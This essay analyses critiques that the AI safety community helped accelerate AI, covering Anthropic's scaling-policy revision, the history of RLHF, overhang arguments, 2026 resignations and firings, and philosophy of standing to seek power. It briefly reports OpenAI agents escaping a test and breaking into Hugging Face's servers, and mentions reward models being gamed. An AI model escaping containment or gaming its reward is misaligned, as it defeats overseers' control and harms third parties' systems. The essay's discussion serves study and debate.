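Another participant, calebp, objected that West was asking for evidence that would not exist. A clever person who had talked themselves into a lucrative job would have thoughtful reasons for it, and would look just like someone who had taken the job for good reasons. West replied that this was no reason to single out corruption as the explanation. Both are right, because if corrupted and uncorrupted people look the same from outside, neither a lack of clear examples nor the presence of many well-paid people with good arguments can show whether the community has been corrupted.

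Selection could also explain West's examples. If the people who went to work on capabilities were always comfortable with it, the money corrupted nobody, but it still drew the least worried people to the places with the most influence. One person told West that the main thing they had learned from a safety fellowship was that they didn't worry about existential risk the way the others did. Such a programme may still help that person get a job at an AI company.

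### The dispute over the scaling policy

Laing gave an example that can be examined in more detail, Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which dates from 2023, is the company's own set of rules for how much protection its models need as they become more capable. In the first version, the company promised to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect against their dangers. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that many readers thought had dropped this promise. The company said it did this because less responsible competitors would take the lead if it stopped alone. Laing called the old plan solid, with "clear red lines", and the new one "vague and practically useless".

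Holden Karnofsky led the revision and defended it on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the AI safety debate. In a post that Transformer quotes, he favoured having companies take more steps that reduce risk without holding them back. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired him to work on this policy. At February's valuation, a co-founder's typical stake of 1.8% was worth almost $7 billion, of which about $1.4 billion would remain after the 80% pledge. He was also defending his own work, and people find their own work hard to judge even when no money is involved.

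But Karnofsky had the same family tie in 2024, when he published a paper for the Carnegie Endowment recommending that companies make promises of this general kind, so the tie alone can't explain why his position changed. By 2026, though, Anthropic was worth about 20 times as much, and its models were much closer to the point where a promise to pause might hurt the company. Someone whose interests were distorting his judgement would be likely to change his mind at that point, but so would an honest person who had just learned how much the promise would hurt the company.

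The critics had interests too, though smaller ones. Laing had little to gain from a quarrel with Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, whose arguments against the revision persuaded Laing, runs the organisation behind LessWrong and depends on donations to fund it. His criticism could put off donors who admire Anthropic and attract others who distrust it. Elmore's campaign depends on people believing that AI companies will not restrain themselves. None of them stood to lose billions by conceding the point, and Laing's suggestion that people give somewhat less weight to those with a large stake seems fair here.

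Anthropic's interests can't settle whether the revision was right, but the policy's history helps. The argument about competitors already appeared in a 2024 version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the government to act. That exception depended on a particular rival's actions, which outsiders could have checked. The new policy relies on competition in general, and Anthropic already had plenty of competitors when it made the original promise. Its defenders could answer that in 2023 the company expected governments to bind every developer by now. That would be a good reason to change course, and a stronger one if Anthropic had written down at the time what it would do if the laws never came.

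The revised policy puts more weight on outside review. It recommends that leading companies have independent bodies check their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky himself pointed out the difficulty that many of the company's employees belong to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic shares would appear to meet the requirement, even if gifts of those shares paid most of its salaries.

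## Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

Ngo's charge rests on what alignment researchers have already built, so it would stand even if Anthropic's staff never gave away a share. In *What just happened?* he goes through the three leading companies and argues that people who joined them to make AI safe did much of the work that produced today's chatbots. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw part of this himself. His other sources are former colleagues and two books about the companies, by Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao.

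### Human feedback, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but does not teach it to follow instructions. If a user types a question, the model may continue with four more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to fix this. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices by the formula

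probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Paul Christiano, whom Ngo considers the most influential alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check unaided. He proposed breaking a hard question into pieces that a person with AI helpers could judge. His colleague Geoffrey Irving proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Ngo knows of only two serious attempts at such methods at OpenAI, and neither made much progress. The researchers instead applied RLHF to larger language models, which led in 2022 to InstructGPT, a version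 of GPT-3 that followed instructions. In Ngo's view, someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same.

Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed for larger models. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving agreed with him, while Christiano, as Ngo understands it, opposed the plan inside the company. Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

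By 2021 another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, was working on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. The safety rationale was that a model would say fewer false things if it could look things up, and several alignment researchers joined the project. One member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

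Christiano has since argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, and that OpenAI could have got a similar result by training the model to imitate good conversations. Ngo replied that OpenAI's raters had preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than 100 times its size trained by imitation. But Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the small model had learned to please those same raters. When a reader pressed Ngo on this, he conceded that correcting for it could shrink the small model's advantage a lot.

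### DeepMind and Anthropic

Senior scientists at DeepMind paid little attention to the first GPT models. They expected advanced AI to come from agents that learned by acting in simulated worlds. Irving moved there from OpenAI and argued that language already contains much of what people have learned from the real world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented RLHF as a way to improve alignment. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted it would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

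Some DeepMind researchers defended this work by arguing that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than agents trained by trial and error. Ngo answers that anyone afraid of trial-and-error training should have been slow to pioneer RLHF, which is a form of it. Alignment researchers at all three companies first scaled up language models and then added RLHF, and he takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because RLHF adjusts a model that has already learned to imitate people, and someone could accept that while fearing an agent that had learned everything by trial and error.

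Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set out to make an AI assistant helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed, so the researchers had to build one, which became the predecessor of Claude. The paper described this as tackling alignment directly, which Ngo finds absurd. A second paper applied RLHF to the assistant. Anthropic then began replacing human judgements with AI judgements, and Ngo thinks it now relies on AI help too heavily to know whether its models are deceiving it.

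He also gives the company some credit. Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and, according to Amodei, held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, the company gave up a chance to become the best-known name in AI, which someone who only wanted power would not have done. One reader asked for confirmation from somebody with less at stake than Amodei.

Ngo had to withdraw one of his claims about Amodei. In 2020 Amodei's team at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. In simplified form,

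prediction error ∝ (number of parameters)<sup>−0.076</sup>,

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the error by about 16%. The result suggested to every rival that more computing power would buy a better model. Ngo praised outsiders who had kept such discoveries to themselves, and wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even this paper. One reader then pointed out that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had inferred Amodei's wishes from the fact that he led the team, and retracted the claim.

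He was right to retract it, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about the rest of his history, because he had guessed at a motive that suited his argument. Another passage in the essay still counts the paper's release as evidence that Amodei had no sensible plan.

### The overhang argument

Many alignment researchers justified speeding up AI by the danger of an overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that would let AI improve suddenly once somebody learned how to use it. They argued that if companies use these resources early, later progress has to wait for new chips, and everyone has more time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

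Suppose that an AI system becomes worrying when it runs on 8,000 chips and dangerous when it runs on 64,000, and that the world's supply starts at 1,000 and doubles every year. If companies use every chip as it arrives, their systems become worrying after three years and dangerous after six, which leaves three years to study them. If nobody builds a large system until year six, all 64,000 chips are already available, and companies might go from worrying systems to dangerous ones in six months. The danger comes at almost the same time, but leaves far less time to study the worrying systems first.

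Ngo objects that the supply of chips was never fixed. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that investment went into computing power. Suppose the worrying systems of year three attract enough money to quadruple the chip supply every year from then on. The dangerous system then arrives after four and a half years. People still get a year and a half of warning, which is more than the late start gave them, but they have lost two years overall.

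He also noticed that people defended speeding up whatever they were working on by assuming that some other obstacle would hold AI back, while their colleagues worked on removing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

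A commenter named Lukas replied that Ngo had misread the argument. The claim, he said, was that working faster would make progress slower at any given level of ability, though everyone agreed it would also bring powerful AI sooner. Slower progress matters because safety research and regulation are easier when nearly dangerous systems exist to study. Ngo had also written that many safety researchers now expect AI to improve its own software without needing more chips, and that this finally defeated the argument. Lukas answered that even this improvement would go more slowly if it began when there were fewer chips.

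Lukas describes the argument correctly, and in the example the early start does give more warning. But the argument also assumed that the supply of chips would respond only weakly to AI's success, and that assumption has held up badly. Another participant thought the attempts to use up the overhang came at about the worst possible time, since AI may begin to improve itself just as investment in chips grows fastest. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends most of Christiano's reasoning, agreed that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

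### Why so few people objected in public

These arguments all depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check, so they leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Colleagues could still have challenged the arguments, but Ngo thinks colleagues seldom did so publicly because they feared criticising powerful people and their community expected them to treat bad arguments as honest mistakes.

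Ngo includes himself in this. While writing the essay, he reread an old post that criticised the field's silence about AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, apparently because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. When Altman argued that racing ahead would be safer, Ngo avoided the thought that Altman might not mean it. He says he only fully accepted that Altman had been lying when he heard about the chip factories. He takes little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because the team he worked with had closed.

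These admissions make his account of himself more believable. They are weaker evidence about other people, because someone who has caught himself rationalising may be too quick to see it in his friends.

Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said the company coached researchers to answer questions about AI causing human extinction by saying that such alarm came from science fiction. Relaxing the rule took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from middle layers of the organisation that did not believe advanced AI was near, not from the top. An outsider would have had trouble telling whether DeepMind's safety researchers were quiet out of fear or because of the company's media policy.

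Some people inside the companies did object. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, recalls telling those involved that the safety case for WebGPT was poor. He chose to study how models exploit flaws in their reward scores, and is confident that this did not make AI more capable. When OpenAI's investment in chips became known, he told colleagues "i told you so". Gao thinks Ngo describes many people accurately, but doesn't recognise his own reasoning in the essay. His example shows that taking the job did not force anyone to accept these arguments. It also suggests that a researcher at OpenAI could see the problem with them at the time, which makes it harder to excuse those who accepted them.

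### The benefits Ngo left out

Marks wrote the fullest defence of alignment work inside the companies. He said he would have made most of the choices Christiano made, and should therefore change course if those choices had done harm. But Ngo had listed the costs and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Many of the most visible faults in an AI product, such as ignoring instructions or making things up, are failures of alignment, so almost any real progress on alignment also helps sell the product.

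Marks then named several ways things could have gone worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can also help with work that has no simple right answer, including some safety research. He thinks the choice to build AI from language models probably played a large part in this. He also gave a scientific defence of doing RLHF first, since nobody could tell whether debate improved on simple human feedback without trying simple feedback.

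However, companies have their own reasons to fix faults that annoy their customers. Another participant argued that companies would have fixed these faults anyway by the time they needed to, so researchers who care about safety should work on problems that companies will neglect. If so, some of the benefits on Marks's list would have arrived without the alignment researchers, just as some of the harms on Ngo's list would have.

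Ngo agreed that much had gone better than he expected, but put most of it down to luck. He compared alignment researchers to people who foresee the First World War and take jobs designing more accurate weapons, hoping to spare civilians. Each may save lives, but their weapons attract investment, and before long nobody can tell who joined to prevent the war. Marks accepted part of the comparison. He also said he publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it would help competitors.

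Marks had a salary from Anthropic and presumably shares, and Ngo had a public position to defend. Each still conceded a point that hurt his own side, which doesn't happen in most disputes about corrupted judgement.

### Rewards for staying out

Jan Kulveit doubted that most people could follow Ngo's advice. His research group in Prague had kept its ideas for making models more capable to itself, and then struggled for money. A field gives people almost no credit for deciding not to do harmful things. Ngo's own example of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit pointed out that if Kokotajlo had been wiser and never joined, he would have lacked the fame that made people listen.

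Kulveit thinks few people can go on refusing money and status for years. Usually their beliefs shift until the rewarded choice looks harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people produce better justifications. Another researcher replied that he could probably earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but would much rather not die. Kulveit knows tens of people who can reason this way, but doesn't expect most people to.

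His reply supports Ngo's account of the problem but weakens the case for Ngo's solution. If beliefs drift towards whatever a community rewards, asking its members for more integrity will mostly work on the few who needed it least. Ngo answered that he is writing for those few, and that small groups can gain influence quickly. He also accepted that his own audience and savings came partly from OpenAI, and that readers should be more sceptical of him as a result. One commenter added that Ngo's attacks on the field had won him a great deal of approval within it.

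Other commenters thought that honest disagreement could explain much of what Ngo blames on bias. People will worry less about making AI systems more capable if they expect those systems to do most of the alignment research, if they care more about how good the future is than about whether humanity survives to see it, or if they think disaster is unlikely and a cure for cancer is close. The commenter who argued this at greatest length thought the community had sped AI up by two to four years at most.

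### Pessimization or ordinary failure

Ngo calls the field's history a case of pessimization, his word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. In an earlier essay he distinguished deliberate attacks by an enemy from cases where a group's own efforts help others do the opposite of what it wants. For example, people who warned that advanced AI would be immensely powerful gave others the idea of building it. He also described groups that sabotage themselves because they fear that solving their problem would leave them with no reason to exist.

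One critic replied that ordinary failure explains these cases well enough. Activists often lose to strong opponents, they sometimes make a mistake big enough to cancel out everything else they did, and opportunists borrow the name of any cause that becomes popular. In each case, an observer will find the activists close to the disaster because they chose to work on the problem. The critic also argued that without the AI safety community, its place would most likely have been taken by a group of enthusiasts who would have noticed the danger much later.

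Ngo accepted that people could use the word to demoralise anyone attempting something difficult. He hopes to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and said it would count against the concept if he failed.

Lukas wanted a stricter definition, under which a group pessimizes a goal only if it leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. Otherwise, one could accuse effective altruists of pessimizing animal welfare because some of them chose to work on AI. A commenter named Tom suggested a narrower charge, that people had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but most of the staff they brought into companies like Anthropic then worked on capabilities, and the justification changed to putting responsible people in charge. Tom thought this damaged their credibility even if the later plan turned out well.

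Tom's version is easier to defend because it compares what people said with what they did. Ngo's version claims that researchers achieved the opposite of what they wanted, which requires some estimate of what they achieved. But he says he can't judge whether speeding up AI was bad for the world.

### Telling motivated reasoning from honest error

A biased person and a mistaken one can make the same bad argument, but the one who made an honest mistake should change their mind when events go against them. Ngo complains that the first version of Christiano's public defence of his work on RLHF did not mention ChatGPT, the most important development since that work. This is a serious omission, but Christiano did at least publish a defence that others could criticise. By Ngo's account, most of the field's other leaders have not.

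If researchers had only made honest mistakes about a hard question, some should have wrongly turned down useful jobs while others wrongly took harmful ones. Ngo instead finds a long series of arguments for building things and joining companies. But his history is about the companies, so the people in it are mostly those whom the arguments persuaded. Others held back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its research private by default. A researcher known as Janus knew for over a year that models do better when they reason step by step, and did not publicise it widely. Gao urged an earlier group of his to keep quiet about the same technique, though he now doubts that it made any difference. A field can therefore look as if it talked itself into joining AI companies when only those already inclined to join did so.

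People who give up prestige are better evidence. Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, left for a small organisation that works on alignment theory, and Christiano later worked in government for a time. One commenter said this should surprise anyone who thinks a desire for importance explains their earlier choices. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading company bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards is consistent with his view. That may be true, but if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, neither is evidence for it.

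Others who left gave up less. By August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", went to Anthropic, as did Schulman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, started his own company. All three may have left on principle, but each kept a leading position in the same industry.

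Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's toughest critics, had warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. He praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train models to summarise text, before it was clear how such work would turn out. He liked that the researchers had foreseen that their method would fail if they optimised the model too hard for reward, and had measured how soon it did. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo said it moved him slightly from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet. Yudkowsky's praise is probably the best single piece of evidence for honest error, since he had no job at OpenAI to protect.

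There is much clearer evidence that the researchers sincerely feared AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. So the money did not create the fear. But Ngo's accusation is about the further belief that the right response was to help build the technology, which became common among safety researchers as jobs at AI companies became common.

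### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested how far safety work and capabilities work had merged, without asking about anyone's motives. The researchers used standard tests to give many language models a general ability score, then checked whether the models that scored well on safety benchmarks were simply the more able ones. One of the researchers wrote beneath Ngo's essay that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general ability, including those that measured how well a model's answers matched human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for.

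If a company doubled the size of its model and changed nothing else, the model's safety score on a benchmark of this kind would probably rise, and the company could announce progress on safety. The researchers recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with ability, so that readers can see how much of a gain comes from greater ability.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer errors may be safer. But the correlation means the problem will tend to shrink as companies pursue their ordinary business, so charitable money would do more elsewhere. The study covered models that are now more than two years old. A reader asked the researcher for results on models from 2025 and 2026, but got no answer.

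### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Funders used the same kinds of argument as researchers. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy suggested the larger arrangement.

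Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A seat on the board would let Karnofsky argue for alignment research, and OpenAI's involvement would make such research more respectable.

Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the companies most worth being close to. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

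Nothing here suggests that anyone acted dishonestly, and few funders would have published so much. But disclosing these relationships could not make up for the lack of an independent opinion. A few months later Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in its grant write-ups, so outsiders could no longer check for them there.

The prediction about OpenAI's importance proved correct. It is much harder to say whether the grant made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, and whether its own involvement was helping. A full public answer would have been useful evidence about how well its reasoning had held up. The grant probably didn't create OpenAI, though some critics suggest it did. OpenAI already had other donors, and people at Open Philanthropy later judged that without the grant it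 would most likely have raised money elsewhere or become a business sooner.

### Leaving and staying in 2026

Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to build models at the frontier. Within weeks, two employees had left and publicly criticised the AI race. Joe Benton, who quit Anthropic's safety team to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because they would lose too much by falling behind.

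Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

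Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, so it is hard to argue that he acted for money. His evidence about Anthropic is more limited than the headlines suggested. He said he had not seen it compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would have to. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. This is close to the mechanism Ngo describes.

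Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statement counts against the idea that people stay only by persuading themselves that everything is fine. It doesn't show whether he is right that he can do more good from inside.

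OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the sensitive information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details.

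The three disputed this. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

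Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. Whoever is right, the dismissals affect other staff. A researcher deciding whether to tell METR something awkward now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a similar dispute, but not exactly what they did wrong. The three wrote that they feared the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

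On 8 October Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He admitted that he had once engaged in motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. Bengio had spent his career at a university, so his case suggests that an interesting problem can bias a scientist even without company money.

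The main argument for staying is that somebody will build advanced AI, and the outcome may depend on how careful those people are. If everyone who fears the technology resigns, the work will be left to people who don't. One commenter on Ngo's essay made this argument and added that campaigners for a pause owe much of their public support to company leaders who spoke about the danger. Marks gave the more practical reason that safety researchers who work with real products learn how models behave in practice and can add protections quickly when a company agrees to use them.

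Each of these arguments also favours keeping a well-paid job, and they apply much better to some jobs than to others. Someone who tests a model for dangerous behaviour can say what work would go undone if they left. The case is much weaker for someone who makes the model more capable and hopes to be present when an important decision is made. Marks himself thinks that speeding up one's favourite company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He also doubts that safety-minded staff should stay to keep their political influence over their employers, and he expects that influence to shrink quickly as AI systems take over more of the companies' research.

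## Can a community lose its standing to act on altruistic grounds?

Even if Ngo is right that people who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful, he needs further steps to conclude that their community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. *What just happened?* contains most of the argument, though not in one place. In order, it goes like this:

1. Members of the AI safety community said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities.
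2. Leading members instead did a large share of the work that advanced capabilities.
3. The rest of the community did not hold them to account.
4. People who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals will probably do so again if they get more power, and a community that lets them is no safer.
5. Nobody has a right to seek power on the ground that they will do good with it unless others have reason to trust them to do that good.
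6. This record belongs to the community as a whole, as well as to the people who made the choices.
7. So the community has no right to seek power on altruistic grounds.

The first four premises are factual claims, though the fourth is a prediction. The fifth is a moral claim. The sixth is partly factual, because it depends on whether the community acts as one body, and partly moral, because it holds members responsible for one another's actions.

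Ngo wants individuals, rather than a tribunal, to hold people to account. He wants them to demand honest public discussion of what happened, and to consider who is willing to have that discussion when they choose whom to work for or fund.

Premise 4 is the weakest of the factual claims. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo's earlier writing, describes a hypothetical campaign against an oil refinery on an important wetland. The campaigners can ally with people who worry about carbon emissions, people who love the countryside and people who dislike noise. The campaign may lose without all of them, but some of these allies may be fighting a solar farm a few years later. Campaigners who end up obstructing clean energy in this way have produced the opposite of what they wanted, but one bad outcome from a reasonable choice is weak evidence of how they would use more power.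 Premise 4 is more convincing when people repeat a mistake and never admit it, so it depends heavily on premise 3.

Ngo writes that he objects to people who care about alignment gaining significant power only when they do so under false pretences and without the integrity to match. He complains that the community treats large donations, or sacrifices such as being vegan, as evidence that someone is trustworthy. Generosity is a poor test of integrity, since Bankman-Fried gave away a lot of money but stole much more.

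Whether premise 5 is true depends on what "standing" means. It can mean being entitled to blame others, having legitimate power over them, or having good reason to trust one's own judgement.

### Standing to blame

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), G. A. Cohen discusses an Israeli ambassador who had condemned Palestinian terrorism. He argues that a condemnation can be correct even if the person making it is in no position to do so. The accused may reply that the critic has done something similar or helped to bring the wrong about. In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), R. Jay Wallace explains what is objectionable about criticizing others when one has done something similar. Someone who blames others for faults she excuses in herself treats her own interest in escaping criticism as more important than theirs.

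Suppose a researcher who helped one company scale up its models in 2020 now condemns a rival for racing. The rival could give both of Cohen's replies. Ngo says something close to the second about Dario Amodei. He argues that Amodei's early racing for OpenAI helped create the problem that Amodei now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic.

Losing this kind of standing has limited effects. The rival may still be reckless, and a regulator should still look at the researcher's evidence. People who lose this standing can also still seek power. A man who drove drunk for years has little standing to criticize other drivers, but he can run for the local council on a promise to make the roads safer.

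So hypocrisy alone doesn't support premise 5, though it does undermine one common reason for seeking power, that everyone else in the race is irresponsible. People who helped start the race can still give this reason, but they must first explain their own part in it. That obligation doesn't apply to researchers who kept their ideas for making models more capable to themselves.

### Legitimate power over other people

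Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane ask in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to make rules. Under their proposed tests, an institution should respect basic human rights, do at least as much good as any feasible alternative, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it. It should also have integrity, which it lacks if it persistently and flagrantly departs from its stated procedures or goals.

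The integrity test is close to Ngo's argument, since he complains that people did something very different from what they had promised. But Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions with charters and officials, and the AI safety community has neither. The test is easier to apply to a company that publishes a safety policy, or to a foundation that says what its grants are for.

Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can be objectionable even when it helps people, because donors who make decisions for people who can't refuse or remove them treat those people as less than equals. In *Between Samaritans and States* (2015), Jennifer Rubenstein argues that international aid organisations sometimes do the work of governments, such as running basic services, so it makes sense to expect of them some of what we expect of governments.

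If this is right, good motives never gave anyone a right to power over others, so the AI safety community can't have lost one. A foundation with a perfect record would still need to answer to the people its decisions affect. Ngo's conclusion would then be true, but it would apply to every group of altruists and have little to do with what happened at OpenAI.

A group's record still matters in practice. People often let a small charity make its own decisions because it has done well so far, and few would insist on elections for the board of a soup kitchen. A group that has broken its promises can't expect the same freedom, especially when its decisions affect everybody.

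Ngo's phrase "gain power" covers kinds of power that require different amounts of legitimacy. Someone who publishes an essay arguing for a pause in AI development needs only to be honest, because readers can ignore the essay. A grantmaker who decides which research groups survive needs more legitimacy, and a company whose products could endanger the public needs much more.

### Structural power-seeking

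Ngo had already written about how the community looks to outsiders. In 2024 he argued that it was structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tended to do things that greatly increased its power, whatever its motives. It raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, recruited students, and favoured people who worried about AI when awarding jobs and grants. It also tried to keep some research secret and to control which values AI systems would have.

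Ngo didn't say that seeking power was wrong, and accepted that nobody can achieve anything without some of it. But he thought the AI safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups did, because its members judged actions by their results, felt that time was short, and concentrated on winning over elites. One reader asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had been any less interested in power. Ngo had no measurements to support the comparison, so it remains an impression.

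Ngo's main point was that outsiders can't see motives. A sincere group that wants control of AI to prevent a disaster looks much like a group that just wants control, so people resist both. His example was the research institute MIRI, which had discussed using a powerful but limited AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI's defenders said this was far from taking over the world. Ngo replied that people would react to the amount of power involved, whatever MIRI intended to do with it.

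Ngo recommended working more on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing safeguards against any group gaining too much power. He also recommended caring less about whether officials already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, because they would start to worry as AI improved. A reader answered that someone who still dismissed the danger probably lacked competence too. Ngo agreed, but said that people who took the danger seriously often lacked other skills, such as acting well in a fast-moving crisis.

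Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, denied that there was a single power base. His organisation could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy, and he had spent much of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism before deciding it would be better if the movement shut down. Ngo replied that Republicans and Democrats fight constantly, yet it often makes sense to treat the US government as one centre of power.

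Each of them is right for a different purpose. Ngo's broad grouping is useful for predicting a backlash, because a senator who distrusts the AI safety community probably won't distinguish Habryka's organisation from Open Philanthropy. It is much less useful for deciding who has lost the right to act on altruistic grounds, because it would hold Habryka responsible for decisions he tried to prevent.

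Other readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than the groups he was criticising. One said that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop companies like his. OpenAI would also benefit if safety advocates became less influential. Ngo added a disclaimer about his job only after a reader asked for one. He said he had left the companies out because everyone already expected them to seek power. That is a fair reason to write about a less familiar case, but it doesn't answer the objection that restraint by safety advocates could leave the companies with even more power.

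Ngo argued in 2024 that seeking power will provoke resistance. A group with a good enough cause might accept that resistance, so this argument alone can't establish the 2026 conclusion that the group has no right to seek power. That conclusion also depends on the group's record and premise 5.

### Trusting one's own judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different case against seeking power in two essays of October 2008. In the first, he imagined a young revolutionary who honestly believes that the tribe's old leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's good. Once in charge, he comes to believe that he deserves several wives and his children deserve more meat. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution had favoured such people because their sincerity helped them win power and their later selfishness left them more descendants.

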